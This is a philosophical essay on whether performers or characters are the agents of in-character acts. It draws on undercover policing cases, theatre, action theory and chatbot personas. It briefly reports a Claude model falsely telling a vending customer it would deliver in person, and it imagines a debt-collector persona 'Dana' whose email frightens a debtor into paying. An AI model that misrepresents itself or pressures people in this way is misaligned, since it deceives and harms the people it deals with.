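# Whether the performer or the character is the agent of acts done in character

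## Performers, characters and the acts in question

An act done in character is something that a performer does as the behaviour of someone else, the character. Actors, undercover police officers, spies and confidence tricksters all do such things. So do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which usually write as a named personality. These cases all raise the question of whether the act is the performer's, the character's or both. In philosophy, the question bears on what an action is and what it takes to intend one. It matters in law because someone must be liable for debts and fines.

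Four cases illustrate the range. In the third act of *Hamlet*, an actor drives a sword through a curtain and kills Polonius, the old courtier hiding behind it. The actor playing Polonius is unharmed.

A London undercover officer, called HN333 in official papers, adopted a cover name and a life story with few details. According to the website Powerbase, he also rented a bedsit as part of his cover. Suppose the landlord wanted a lease and HN333 signed it in the cover name.

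In the 1919 English case *Phillips v Brooks Ltd*, a man in a jeweller's shop said he was Sir George Bullough of St James's Square. The jeweller had heard of Sir George and confirmed the address, so he let the man take a ring in exchange for a cheque. The cheque bounced. By then someone else had the ring, and the jeweller sued to get it back.

The last case is imaginary but ordinary. A letting agency names its chatbot Clara. After a tenant reports a leaking pipe, a plumber receives an email signed "Clara" ordering a repair for Tuesday.

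### Three answers

The simplest answer is that the performer is the agent. The person who wields the sword or signs the lease existed before the part began and will exist after it ends. The police can arrest that person, and a jeweller can sue him. Someone who takes this view can treat the character as a manner of acting, rather like an accent. A man who orders lunch in a French accent does not create a second person who orders it. The view is harder to apply to Clara, because no human body performs her acts and "the AI system" is much less clearly defined than a man with a sword.

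Others will want to say that the character did it. Any sensible explanation of why the sword went through the curtain is about Hamlet, who thinks that the uncle who murdered his father is hiding there. Nothing in the actor's own life explains the thrust, and he may be fond of the man behind the curtain. Other people also take themselves to be dealing with the character. The landlord knows the tenant by the character's name, and the plumber takes the order to be from Clara. The jeweller's case is a problem for this view. Sir George Bullough was a real person, and he bought no ring. If the character bought it, "the character" has to mean the figure that the buyer presented to the jeweller, and nobody could bill that figure for the ring.

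Saying that both the performer and the character did it fits the way people talk. A theatregoer can say that the lead fumbled his sword and that Hamlet killed the wrong man without seeming to contradict himself. But "both" is ambiguous. It may mean that the actor moved a prop in the theatre while Hamlet killed a man in the story. Nobody dies outside the story, so these are separate acts with separate agents. Or it may mean that the performer and the character both act in the real world, so that two parties signed the landlord's lease. The first reading works well for theatre. It does little to explain the lease, because the landlord really has let a room and there is no story in which to place the second signatory.

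### Four questions

Some of the disagreement disappears once four meanings of "Whose act was it?" are separated. The question can be about who did it, meaning whose behaviour it was, or who intended it, meaning whose aims and plans the behaviour served. It can be about who is bound by it, such as who must now pay the rent, honour an order to a plumber or pay a fine. It can also be about who is to blame, meaning whom others may fairly resent, punish or sue. In daily life the same person is usually the answer to all four, so people confuse them. A woman who signs a lease in her own name moves the pen, intends to rent the flat, owes the rent, and is at fault if she doesn't pay it.

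The four were distinct at a protest in Richmond, on the edge of London, in 1972. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023), the first report from a British public inquiry into officers who infiltrated political groups, describes the case. An officer known as HN298 joined the Metropolitan Police's Special Demonstration Squad towards the end of 1971 and took the name Michael Scott. Under that name he joined the Putney branch of the Young Liberals, whose members made him their membership secretary within a fortnight of the first meeting on record. On 12 May 1972 he was with anti-apartheid protesters outside a hotel where a rugby team bound for a tour of South Africa was about to board a coach. About twenty people sat down to stop the coach. Uniformed police arrested fourteen, including HN298, and charged them with obstructing the highway and obstructing a constable.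 He stood trial as Michael Scott and, like the other defendants, pleaded not guilty. The magistrates convicted him on both charges and fined him £10.

Identifying who did the acts is the easy part. The police took away one man, himself a policeman, under the name Michael Scott.

It is harder to say who intended to stop the coach. The character, known to the other protesters as Michael Scott, wanted it stopped, while HN298, the officer playing him, was there to gather intelligence on people who wanted that. The intention behind the plea of not guilty is even less straightforward. A solicitor had recommended the plea to everyone arrested. HN298 had reported the arrest to his superiors, and a deputy assistant commissioner, Ferguson Smith, decided that so long as the charges stayed as they were the officer "will have to go through with it". At least part of the intention behind the plea was therefore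 Smith's, although he was not on trial.

The court made its order against Michael Scott. Presumably HN298 had to pay the £10, since he was the one who had answered to that name. But the conviction was in a name he would stop using when the job ended, so it may not have been the same burden as a conviction in a name he had to keep.

If sitting in front of a coach was wrong, HN298, the officer undercover as Michael Scott, was to blame for his share of it. The Undercover Policing Inquiry treated what happened in court as the graver matter. For the first time, the police deliberately decided not to tell either the prosecutor or the court that an undercover officer had taken part in the events and was one of the defendants. Officers senior to HN298 approved the decision, and the detective inspector who ran his unit noted afterwards that the outcome had been good for the squad. In January 2023,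 more than fifty years later, Kingston Crown Court allowed an appeal in the case. Much of the blame therefore falls on people who were neither the performer nor the character, and nobody could have identified them by asking whether HN298 or Michael Scott "really" did it.

Blame can also be divided without a trial or orders from above. *Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis & Anor* (Boyd, Zellick and Lieven, 2021) is a judgment on the conduct of Mark Kennedy, an officer who lived among activists in Nottingham as Mark Stone and deceived one of them, Kate Wilson, into a long sexual relationship. Although the police conceded that Kennedy had acted outside his authority, they also conceded that they had failed in their own duty to Wilson, because the officer responsible for supervising Kennedy had not done so properly.

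### Open and hidden roles

A role is open, like Hamlet, when everyone present knows that it is a role, and hidden, like Michael Scott, when somebody present does not. The sociologist Erving Goffman worked out a finer vocabulary for this difference. When a role is open, people interpret the behaviour accordingly, so a theatre audience doesn't call an ambulance when Polonius is stabbed. When a role is hidden, the people who don't know take the behaviour at face value and respond with real acts of their own. The jeweller hands over a ring, the landlord hands over keys, and the Young Liberals hand over their membership list. The judge in *Phillips v Brooks Ltd* held that the jeweller had meant to sell to the man in front of him, so ownership of the ring had passed despite the fraud.

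A role can be hidden from some people and open to others. Michael Scott was an open role to HN298's superiors, who discussed his court case in notes to one another, but a hidden one to the magistrates and his fellow defendants. He attended two of the defendants' meetings before the trial. At one they went over press photographs that might serve as evidence, and at the other they heard what their solicitor had advised. A role can also stop being hidden from one person at a time. In February 1973 a woman at a meeting at the London School of Economics recognised another of the squad's officers as a policeman, and the squad immediately withdrew him and two colleagues.

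Hidden roles vary widely in the evidence that supports them. The man who bought the ring had little more than his claim to be Sir George and a chequebook. The jeweller correctly confirmed that Sir George lived at the address given, but this did not show that the customer was Sir George. HN333 tried to get a passport in his cover name and failed. Mark Kennedy was far better equipped. Kate Wilson's barrister, as reported in *Undercover officers’ sexual relationships encouraged or tolerated, tribunal told*, described a passport, bank cards, phones and laptops, all in the false identity, and a flat that the police paid for. A landlord or bank that carefully checked Kennedy's papers in the name of Mark Stone would have been examining documents supplied by the state.

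Roles also differ in how long they last. An actor's part ends when the curtain comes down, but by the early 1970s a typical officer in the Special Demonstration Squad stayed undercover for about four years. The Metropolitan Police's *SDS Tradecraft Manual*, an internal guide, warned recruits that they would be "living a lie" in their personal time as well as at work, and that they would have to get by on their wits until they felt comfortable "in the role". Over four years a person in a role makes friends, pays bills and gets arrested, and it becomes difficult to say which of these things he does as the character and which he does as himself.

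### How a language model comes to speak as a character

Understanding Clara's case requires knowing how a language model generates text. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ). Software draws one token from that distribution, which is called sampling, then adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this process in detail. Because each token is drawn from a distribution, the same question can get different replies.

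Developers first train the model only to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel in a novel. To produce a conversation, they lay the text out like a script, with turns for a user and an "Assistant", and have the model fill in the Assistant's turns. In post-training, they adjust the model's parameters to make those turns more helpful and accurate and less harmful. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the name "the Assistant" only for the character in the script, not for the model that generates the lines.

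A company that builds a product on the model can put its own instructions before the conversation, in a system prompt that users do not normally see. The company can give the model a new name and role with a line stating that the assistant is Clara from a particular letting agency.

Everything described so far is text, but the email goes out through a tool call. The system prompt, or other text supplied with it, describes the tools. When the model's tokens form a request in the agreed format, with an address and a message, ordinary software reads the request and sends the email. The software then adds the outcome to the tokens, and the model continues from there.

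Whether Clara is an open role depends on who is reading. The tenant probably knows that Clara is a chatbot, though not what the system prompt contains. The plumber has an email signed with a woman's name and may never wonder whether a woman wrote it. Sometimes a model gives its character much more than a name. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that, while running a vending business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It could not make that delivery, but a tool call from the same sort of system can place a real order or move real money. Shanahan and colleagues observe that a person tricked out of his savings this way would take little comfort from hearing that the chatbot was only playing a part.

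## One act under several descriptions

Suppose that Mark Kennedy, the officer who lived among activists as Mark Stone, signed a lease on a flat. One witness might report that Kennedy signed it, another that the man called Stone did, and a police file might record that an officer had strengthened his cover. An influential tradition in the philosophy of action treats these as three descriptions of one event, rather than three acts with perhaps more than one agent. If this is right, a character is much less like a second agent than the words "Stone did it" suggest.

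### The pump and the light switch

The best-known example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is working the handle of a pump that supplies a house with drinking water, and he knows that someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. He is moving his arm, pumping water, refilling the house's supply and poisoning the people inside. He is also making the pump click in a rhythm, which he may not have noticed. The example raises the question of how many actions he is performing.

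Anscombe holds that a man pumping water performs one action, which can be described in several ways. To find out which descriptions it is intentional under, she asks him why he is doing it. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, he is moving his arm because he is pumping, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the water supply. Each answer redescribes the same movement to include more of its surroundings. If he is asked why he is clicking out a rhythm and says he had no idea that he was, the action is not intentional under that description. Similarly, Oedipus struck a man intentionally, but the same blow was unintentional under the description "striking his father".

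The description matters when people hold someone responsible. According to God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame, one question is whether the person knew, or should have known, that the description fit what he was doing. A man who did not know about the poison would still be poisoning the household, but not intentionally.

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), Donald Davidson gives the example of flipping a switch, turning on the light and illuminating the room. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson says that he need have done only one thing, of which he has given four descriptions. His wish for light was his reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the prowler, although the two were the same act. A reason therefore explains an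 act only under certain descriptions.

What a language model does can also be described in several ways. Suppose a collection agency tells a model, in its system prompt, that it is Dana, a debt collector who writes to people with overdue accounts. The model emits tokens that form a tool call, software carries out the call, and an email signed "Dana" reaches a man who owes £300. He had meant to dispute the bill, but the email mentions court, and it frightens him into paying that evening. Following Anscombe and Davidson, emitting the tokens, sending the email and frightening the man may be one event under descriptions that include more or fewer of its consequences. This is a reason not to assign them to separate agents, with the model emitting the tokens and Dana making the threat.

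### Davidson's test for agency

In his 1971 essay "Agency", Davidson uses three cases of spilled coffee to examine whose act an event is. If he spills the coffee on purpose, he is the agent. He is also the agent if he tips out his cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea, because tipping out the cup was intentional and was the same act as spilling the coffee. If someone jiggles his hand, the spilling is not his action, because he did nothing intentionally.

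On Davidson's account, a person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what they did under which they did it intentionally. His example is Hamlet, who intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius. Since the man behind the curtain is Polonius, there is only one killing, and Hamlet is its agent however anyone describes it.

For Davidson, whether an act was intentional depends on how it is described, but whether it was yours does not. This distinction helps with acts done in a role, such as those of HN298, the officer whom police arrested as Michael Scott outside the rugby team's hotel. He may not have wanted to delay the team, but if he joined the obstruction to keep his place among the protesters, he did something intentionally, and that same act obstructed the highway. The obstruction was therefore his act, just as spilling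 the coffee was Davidson's. We can identify its agent without appealing to Michael Scott's opinions about apartheid.

### How an act takes in its consequences

Once a person has done one thing, ordinary speech lets us describe him as doing each of its consequences too. Davidson calls this the "accordion effect", a term he takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. For example, a man moves his finger, which flicks a switch, which lights a room, which alerts a prowler. We can say that the man moved his finger, flicked the switch, lit the room or alerted the prowler.

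We can describe an act by its consequences without adding anything to the act itself. Davidson imagines a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. To kill someone is to do something that causes his death, and she did that when she moved her hand. Once the poison is in, nothing remains for her to do. In Davidson's words, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He conceded in a later note that this is misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body. He also uses "movement" broadly, to include standing still, deciding and computing. For the machine that writes as Dana, the nearest equivalent is probably producing tokens, and the email and the fright are the consequences.

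The accordion effect applies, though, only if the person did something intentionally to begin with. An officer who presses a button to summon tea, and so fires the torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, has sunk the *Bismarck*. If a wave throws him against the same button, he has not sunk it, even though the ship still goes down.

Redescribing an act by its effects works only for agents. When Jones swings a bat and the ball goes through a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. We do say that the ball broke it, but Davidson takes this as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. So "the system frightened him" is ambiguous, because it might describe an agent's act, like "Jones broke the window", or only a cause, like "the ball broke the window", and both have the same grammar.

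It is even harder to say who did what when another person's intentional act is involved. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally, nobody will conclude that Jones shot Clifford, but Davidson leaves open whether we would say that Jones killed Clifford. Similarly, whoever frightened the man who owed £300 got him to pay, but the man himself made the payment, and did so intentionally.

### What a character adds

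If Kennedy signed the lease, then the man called Stone signed it, because the man called Stone was Kennedy. Both descriptions refer to the same person making the same movement of a pen. "He signed as Stone" adds how he signed, as "he signed in green ink" would, and doesn't describe a second signing. How he signed still matters, because the landlord might have refused a tenant who signed as a police officer.

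"Hamlet killed Polonius" does not describe a second act, for a different reason. The actor's thrust caused no death, so it was not a killing under any description. The sentence is true in the story, but it does not redescribe anything that happened on the stage.

In each case, the character adds a new description of what the performer did ("signing as Stone", "playing Hamlet") but no second act. This is the main argument that the performer is the only agent, though some cases seem to count against it.

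Names can make it unclear whether a sentence is about a second person. If "Stone" is just what people called Kennedy, "Mark Stone signed the lease" is true and reports the same event as "Kennedy signed the lease". If "Stone" means a man who really had the history Kennedy told people about, the sentence is false, because no such man signed it. Similarly, "the man who said he was Sir George bought the ring" is true and reports the one purchase the jeweller's customer made. Outside a story, neither sentence has a true reading about an additional tenant or buyer.

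Accidents on stage are a better test, because that is where events in the story and in the theatre are closest. Suppose that someone has left a real point on the sword and the actor playing Hamlet wounds his colleague. By the accordion effect, we can describe the actor's thrust in terms of its consequence and say that he wounded the man playing Polonius. He didn't intend to wound him, but he was intentionally playing a stabbing, so the wounding was his act. Hamlet doesn't help explain whose act it was, because he has no quarrel with the colleague and his victim in the story is dead, not wounded.

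According to Davidson, a reason explains an act only if the agent acted *because* of it. The actor playing Hamlet thrusts because the scene calls for it, so the actor's reasons explain the thrust, not Hamlet's, as a defender of the character might claim. An undercover officer may, over several years, come to share some of the aims he at first only professed. If he then acts on them, they are his own reasons, and he is still the agent.

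All this assumes that a character has no intentions beyond the performer's. That is safe enough for human performers, since each is one person with one set of beliefs and wants, however confused, but it is less obviously safe for Dana.

### Goldman's rival view

Alvin Goldman denied that these descriptions pick out one act. He set out his view in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) and defended it again in the 1994 article *Action and Crime*, which holds that each act is an instance of exactly one property. Saying "hello" is one property and saying "hello" very loudly is another, so a man who answers the phone by shouting "hello" performs two acts.

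Goldman relies mainly on the principle that if two things are the same thing, whatever is true of one is true of the other. In his example, a man who has just quarrelled with his wife says "hello" loudly on the phone. His temper explains why he said it loudly but not why he said "hello", because he would have said that anyway. Goldman concludes that saying "hello" and saying it loudly are different acts, because they have different causes.

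In another of his examples, a secret agent has agreed to identify himself by saying that he has come to pick up the garbage. He says it openly, and by saying it he secretly signals who he is. If the saying and the signalling were one act, that act would be both secret and not secret.

Goldman connects such acts with the word "by". A chess player moves his queen by moving his hand, checkmates his opponent by moving his queen, and gives him a heart attack by checkmating him. The relation runs one way, since the player does not move his queen by checkmating his opponent. Goldman draws the acts as a tree, with a basic act such as the hand movement at the root. Some links are causal, such as the one between the checkmate and the heart attack. *Cascades II* (Löbner 2017) lists "conventional" links as another of Goldman's kinds, and the link between moving the queen and checkmate seems a natural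 example, since checkmate depends on the rules of chess.

On Goldman's view, an act involves an agent and a property that the agent exemplifies at a time. Adding "as Stone" changes the property but not the agent. So even if signing the lease and signing it as Stone are different acts, his view doesn't support the conclusion that Kennedy did one and the character, Stone, did the other.

Norvin Richards, a critic of Goldman, pointed out that Gerald Ford was the most powerful American in virtue of being President, and not the other way round, yet the President and the most powerful American were the same man. Goldman replied that he had tried to show only that the *acts* were different, not that the agents were. So his tree may include signing as Stone as a separate act, but Kennedy is the agent of every act on it.

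Goldman's view does let us say more precisely what the character changes. Suppose the agency had left out the line about Dana. The system might still have emailed the man about his £300, in a milder tone. If so, the line explains why the system wrote as a stern debt collector, but not why it wrote at all. For Goldman, writing to the man and writing to him as a stern debt collector are two acts with different causes. Davidson's defenders can answer that there was one act of sending with several features, some of which the prompt explains. Goldman thinks this answer concedes most of what he wants, because features with their own causes must be distinguished as finely as he distinguishes acts. Jennifer Hornsby suggests a wording that avoids some of this dispute, on which there is one action but several *things done*, such as flipping the switch and turning on the light.

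Counting acts also raises a question about when an act ends. Suppose the email goes out on Monday, the agency shuts the system down that night, and the man reads the email on Tuesday. If the frightening lasts until he is frightened, the system was still frightening him after the agency shut it down. If it ended on Monday, the system frightened him before he read the email. Both sound wrong. Goldman argues that his side can accept either answer, so the puzzle doesn't decide between him and Davidson. Neither answer implies that Dana does anything on Tuesday.

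### Who did what in Dana's case

Dana's case has four candidates for the agent. The *model* is the trained network, which computes probabilities. The *deployed system* is the model running with the sampling software, the prompt and the email tool. The *persona* is Dana, and the *operator* is the collection agency. In the table, "as presented" means the email presents Dana as doing or wanting the thing, and "as a cause" means the candidate helped bring about the result, whether or not it acted.

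| Description | Model | Deployed system | Persona (Dana) | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an automated debt collector | No | No | No | Yes |
| Computed a probability for each next token | Yes | Yes, through the model | No | No |
| Emitted the tokens of the tool call | Only with sampling software | Yes | No | As a cause |
| Wrote under the name "Dana" | Only with sampling software | Yes | No: Dana is the figure presented | As a cause |
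| Sent the email | As a cause | Yes | As presented | Yes, by means of the system |
| Frightened the man into paying | As a cause | As a cause | As presented | As a cause |
| Wanted the debt paid | Disputed | Disputed | As presented | Yes |

Dana's column has no plain "yes". What someone fears can differ from what caused the fear. A child who hears a floorboard creak may be afraid of a ghost, but the floorboard frightened her. Similarly, the man's fear was of a debt collector called Dana, but an email caused it, so his fear of Dana doesn't show that Dana frightened him.

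The distinction between model and system also matters, because the model would not have sent the email without the software around it. Someone who says "the model" sent it is probably using the word loosely for the whole system, much as one might say that a man's brain signed a lease.

### The missing intention

The analysis so far mostly identifies who caused what. For Davidson, causing something counts as an act only if what the agent did was intentional under some description, and he adds that the agent must know what he is doing under some description. The operator most easily meets these conditions, if a company can intend things. If it can't, we can look to the employee who wrote the prompt. Somebody at the agency meant to set up an automated debt collector. If the system is only an elaborate tool, the accordion effect lets us describe the agency's act as frightening the man, whether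 or not it intended to.

But suppose the system acted intentionally when it wrote to him. Then the agency's position is closer to that of Jones, who got Smith to shoot. The agency caused the email and may be just as much to blame, but it no longer follows so simply that the agency frightened him. Whether the system has an intention therefore also affects how we describe what the people behind it did.

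Davidson's 1963 essay argues that someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and believes that this act is of that kind, and that the attitude and belief together cause the act. The email may well contain the words "I want to help you settle this account". Those words present Dana as wanting something, but they don't show that any such want, in Dana or in the system, produced the tokens. It is disputed whether anything in a language model deserves to be called a want or a belief, and also whether it would belong to the model or to the persona.

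There may be something between an intention and nothing at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider that directs its legs to get across a table. Its walk has a purpose and counts as action in a fairly weak sense, but lacks the richer psychology of much human action. The system behind Dana might be like that. If this sort of purpose is not enough for an intention, though, the system did not act on Davidson's test when the email went out. The operator would then be the only agent on the sending side, and the operator's last intentional act in the matter might have been writing a prompt several weeks before.

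## Pretending to act and really acting

Two papers from 1958, both called "Pretending", give reasons to doubt that pretending to do something rules out really doing it. If it did, much of what people do in character would not really happen, and the performer would have less to answer for. For example, the Putney Young Liberals made HN298, an officer they knew as Michael Scott, their membership secretary. A defender who said that he never really held the post, because he was only pretending, would be assuming that he could not do both.

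### The man who cleaned the windows

"Pretending", by the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, appears in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961) and replies to Errol Bedford. Bedford had claimed that pretence has a limit, so that a man who smashes the furniture can no longer be pretending to be angry. Austin thought that a man with enough at stake might bite the carpet just to make his pretended anger convincing. He also imagined a party guest who has to pretend to be a hyena and bites a piece out of someone's calf. Although the guest has not become a hyena, he has gone too far to plead that he was only pretending.

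Bedford's limit is more plausible for physical acts, since someone pretending to bite your calf must stop short of biting it. Austin tests the limit on three cases. In the first, a magician pretends to saw a girl in half and must not actually do it. In the second, two miscreants caught by surprise pretend to be sawing a tree, and may have to cut into it to be convincing. In the third, a man cleans the windows of a house, and cleans them well, while noting the valuables inside. Austin says this man is actually cleaning the windows the whole time he is pretending to clean them.

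On Austin's analysis, a pretender uses his public behaviour to disguise something, so a person can pretend to be doing something by really doing it, provided that doing it conceals something else. The window cleaner is hiding his interest in the valuables, and he can keep hiding it while he really cleans the windows. The magician is hiding the fact that he isn't sawing the girl, so if he did saw her, he would have nothing left to hide and would no longer be pretending.

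In *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, Anscombe gives a simpler account, on which pretending is "trying to appear what you are not". She agrees with Austin that someone can pretend to be what he in fact is. A man might pretend that he has been poisoned when, unknown to him, he has. But she thinks the window cleaner is pretending only because he falsely appears to be cleaning windows in the ordinary course of things. Doing something else at the same time, such as composing verse, wouldn't make that appearance false. If he is the regular cleaner on his regular day, he may be eyeing the valuables without pretending to clean.

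Bayne (2003), in *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending*, captures the difference by moving one word. The man is *pretending merely* to be cleaning the windows, not *merely pretending* to be cleaning them. The members had appointed HN298 their membership secretary, so he really was their membership secretary. He was likewise pretending merely to be that, when he was also a policeman, and he really did whatever he did in the post.

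Austin thought that a pretender, in the basic case, must mislead people by performing in their presence. Anscombe disagreed, and according to Bayne one of her examples is a man who pretends to be angry in a letter. Her view suits cover identities better, because they rely so much on paperwork. But she also requires a pretender to have a purpose and the idea that something can be gained by *seeming*, so a six-month-old baby who roars to be picked up isn't pretending to be in pain. An email signed "Dana" may falsely appear to come from a human debt collector, whatever produced it. For Anscombe, though, the system that produced it is pretending only if it has that idea. If it doesn't, the collection agency may still be pretending to employ someone called Dana.

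### Two layers of intention

Austin did not count acting in a play as pretending, and an actor playing Hamlet doesn't hide that he is an actor. Still, his performance involves two different intentions. The actor intends to portray a stabbing, which requires other intentions, such as keeping the blade away from the other actor. Hamlet, in the story, intends to kill the man behind the curtain. The actor needs to know what Hamlet intends in order to portray it, but he need not intend it himself.

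John Searle's "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975) explains how someone can pretend without deceiving anyone. A man who pretends to be Richard Nixon to get past the Secret Service intends to deceive, but a man who does so in a game of charades only behaves as if he were Nixon. Searle takes fiction and theatre to involve the second kind of pretence. He adds that people pretend to perform a complex act by really performing simpler acts that are parts of it. For example, someone pretending to hit another person really moves his arm and fist, and children pretending to drive a parked car really turn the steering wheel.

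Searle applies the same idea to speech. Someone who asserts something is normally committed to its truth, and should believe it and be able to offer evidence for it. A novelist really writes the sentences, but conventions she shares with her readers suspend those commitments. Likewise, an actor really utters the words of a promise but only pretends to promise, so on Searle's account he takes on no obligation.

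For Searle, then, part of any performance is real and the rest is pretended, and we can ask where the real part ends. The actor playing Hamlet really thrusts a sword, but the rest (the wound and the killing of the wrong man) is pretended. In HN298's case, much more is real, including the meetings and the post.

Kendall Walton starts from children's games in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990). Some children in a wood agree that tree stumps are bears. Each stump is then what Walton calls a prop, something that makes things true in the game. A stump in a thicket where none of the children has looked is, in the game, a bear that nobody has noticed. Actors are both players and props, since what they do with their bodies helps to determine what is true in the story. A character can therefore do things that nobody planned. If an actor playing Hamlet trips on his way to the curtain and carries on,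 the audience may reasonably conclude that Hamlet tripped.

Searle thought that whether a text is fiction depends on what its author intended. Walton disagreed, and gave the example of cracks in a rock that happen to spell out a story about three bears. If he is right, a character can appear in text that nobody intended as fiction, so a language model could produce one even if it has no intentions. But the example also raises a difficulty for the view that the character is the agent of real acts, because the bears act only within their story and nobody would blame them for anything outside it.

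### Playing an avatar and playing oneself

David Velleman thinks that the two layers of intention sometimes merge. His essay "Bodies, Selves" (2008) is about virtual worlds such as *Second Life*, where players each steer an animated figure, or avatar. Unlike a child playing make-believe, who can announce that the carpet is now a lake, a player in a virtual world has to go and look to find out what is behind a wall. According to Velleman, such a player doesn't usually ask what his avatar would want, or intend to make it true in the story that the avatar crosses a bridge. He intends to cross the bridge, and this intention is real and belongs to him, although the crossing is fictional.

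On this view, the avatar is more like a second body than a second person. This won't be true of every player. Someone who spends the evening as a ruthless smuggler and asks himself what a smuggler would do has two layers of intention again. But much of an undercover officer's day may well resemble the simpler case. When HN298 set off for a meeting of the defendants, he presumably just meant to get there. He didn't need a further intention on Michael Scott's behalf.

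In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman extends the comparison with theatre to all agents, describing each as an improvising actor who plays himself. An improviser playing a jealous husband works out what it would make sense for such a man to do next, and does it without being jealous. A person who plays himself also does what makes sense given his character's motives, but he really has those motives and they move him to act. If he storms out, he does so partly because he is jealous and partly because storming out makes sense to him as something a jealous man like himself would do.

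On Velleman's picture, the gap between performer and character is only the gap between a person and his idea of himself. This weakens the excuse "I was only playing a part", because we can ask whose motives the part drew on. Someone who has been Mark Stone for years probably often improvises from his own tastes and loyalties. But we can't use Velleman's picture alone to work out which acts are pretended. If everyone is always playing someone, the fact that a man was playing someone doesn't show whether he really struck a blow or bought a ring.

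### Does the pretence suspend the effect?

A rough test is to take what an act normally brings about and ask whether the pretence stops it from happening.

In a stage blow, the pretence suspends the usual effect of the act. The fist passes in front of the other actor's face, he jerks his head back, and somebody supplies the noise of the impact. A punch normally hurts, but this one does not, because the actor only pretends to land it. If he misjudges the distance and breaks the other man's nose, the pretence has failed to suspend the effect, as it did when Hamlet's sword had a real point.

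In a stage kiss, the actors really kiss, but they pretend to kiss as lovers do. Their lips meet, so one can catch the other's cold, and it matters whether both agreed to it. Because the kiss is part of a performance, it doesn't convey what it normally would, and the audience isn't entitled to conclude that the two actors are in love.

An actor who smokes a cigarette on stage inhales smoke even though he is acting. He smokes to portray a man who smokes, just as Austin's man cleaned windows to seem like an honest window cleaner. If the company gives him a herbal cigarette, he avoids the nicotine because the prop has changed, not because he is acting, and he still inhales smoke.

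Suppose an undercover officer buys cannabis from a dealer. His only pretence is that he is an ordinary customer. This doesn't make the purchase any less real, since the dealer ends up with the money and the officer with the drug. It does affect what happens next, because the cannabis will go into an evidence bag.

The test has to be applied to each effect separately, because a pretence can suspend one effect of an act and leave the others in place. For some acts, there is little that a pretence could suspend. Austin mentions a man who tries to amuse a party by pretending to behave vulgarly, when at that kind of party even the pretence is vulgar. An effect may also fail for reasons unrelated to pretence. If someone secretly loads an assassin's gun with blanks, the assassin who fires it is not pretending to shoot. Similarly, if researchers test a model with a dummy email tool, the tool, not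 the persona, prevents the email from arriving. With a working tool, the email that the model writes as Dana reaches the debtor just as one written under no name would.

This test settles whether somebody really did something, but not who intended it or what was going on in the performer while he did it.

### Actors in a brain scanner

Performers sometimes report that they change while playing a role. Anscombe imagines an actor who says that when he plays an angry man he really is angry, and that he means the angry words. She thinks it would be stupid to argue over whether "really angry" is correct, so long as everyone is clear about the facts. It would be different if an actor in *King Lear* said he felt agonising pain when his character lost his eyes, because if we believed him, we would have to call it pain.

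*The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet* (Brown, Cockett and Yuan, 2019) reports a study of fifteen young actors, eleven of them women, using fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. All had trained at the same Canadian university in a method that stresses a character's thoughts and feelings. During the scans they answered hypothetical questions, such as whether they would tell their parents if they fell in love. They answered as themselves in one scan, as they thought a close friend would in another, as themselves but in a British accent in a third, and as Romeo or Juliet at the time of the balcony scene in a fourth. Each scan had nine questions, and the actors had six seconds to consider each one and twelve to answer it silently.

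When the actors answered as Romeo or Juliet, parts of the prefrontal cortex near the midline were less active than when they answered as themselves. Other studies have linked these areas with thinking about oneself, and Brown and colleagues suggest that acting may involve a "loss of self". The precuneus, further back in the brain, was more active during acting than in any other condition. Brown and colleagues connect this with the divided attention that acting teachers describe, in which the actor is himself and someone else at once.

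The drop in prefrontal activity is poor evidence that Juliet had taken over from the actor as the agent. Speaking in a British accent produced a similar, though weaker, drop, and in that condition the researchers had told the actors to keep their own identities and give their own answers. The procedure also depended on the actors' remaining in charge. Before the acting scan, they took as long as they liked to get into character, 67 seconds on average, and then squeezed an alarm bell to show that they were ready, which Juliet would have had no reason to do.

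Brown and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The actors were students who had to lie still and improvise, whereas most stage actors speak rehearsed lines. They already knew their own opinions and their friends' but had to make up Romeo's or Juliet's, which alone might explain some of the differences. The sample of fifteen was small, and the comparisons began from a lenient statistical threshold, which raises the risk of false positives.

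In later research, actors could move around. Greaves (2026) reviews this young field in *Theatre-Neuroscience*, including her team's experiment with six professional actors from Flute Theatre in London. The actors rehearsed part of *A Midsummer Night's Dream* in pairs, wearing headgear that measures blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light. From time to time they heard their own name or their partner's. Two areas of the left prefrontal cortex responded less strongly to an actor's own name during acting than during control tasks, such as reading a prologue out of character. The researchers summarized this in *The Psychologist* (2024) as actors suppressing their sense of self.

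Six people's responses to a spoken name are limited evidence for that conclusion. Someone rehearsing a scene with a partner is busy, and busy people may respond less to their names even when they aren't playing anyone else. Lim, Carollo and colleagues (2023), in *Decreased activation in left prefrontal cortex during role-play*, found a drop in activity on the same side of the brain during psychodrama, a form of therapy in which people act out scenes. But we can't tell from lower activity in a region which mental process has weakened. Greaves reports that another team is now repeating the *Romeo and Juliet* experiment.

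## How a shared frame settles what is being done

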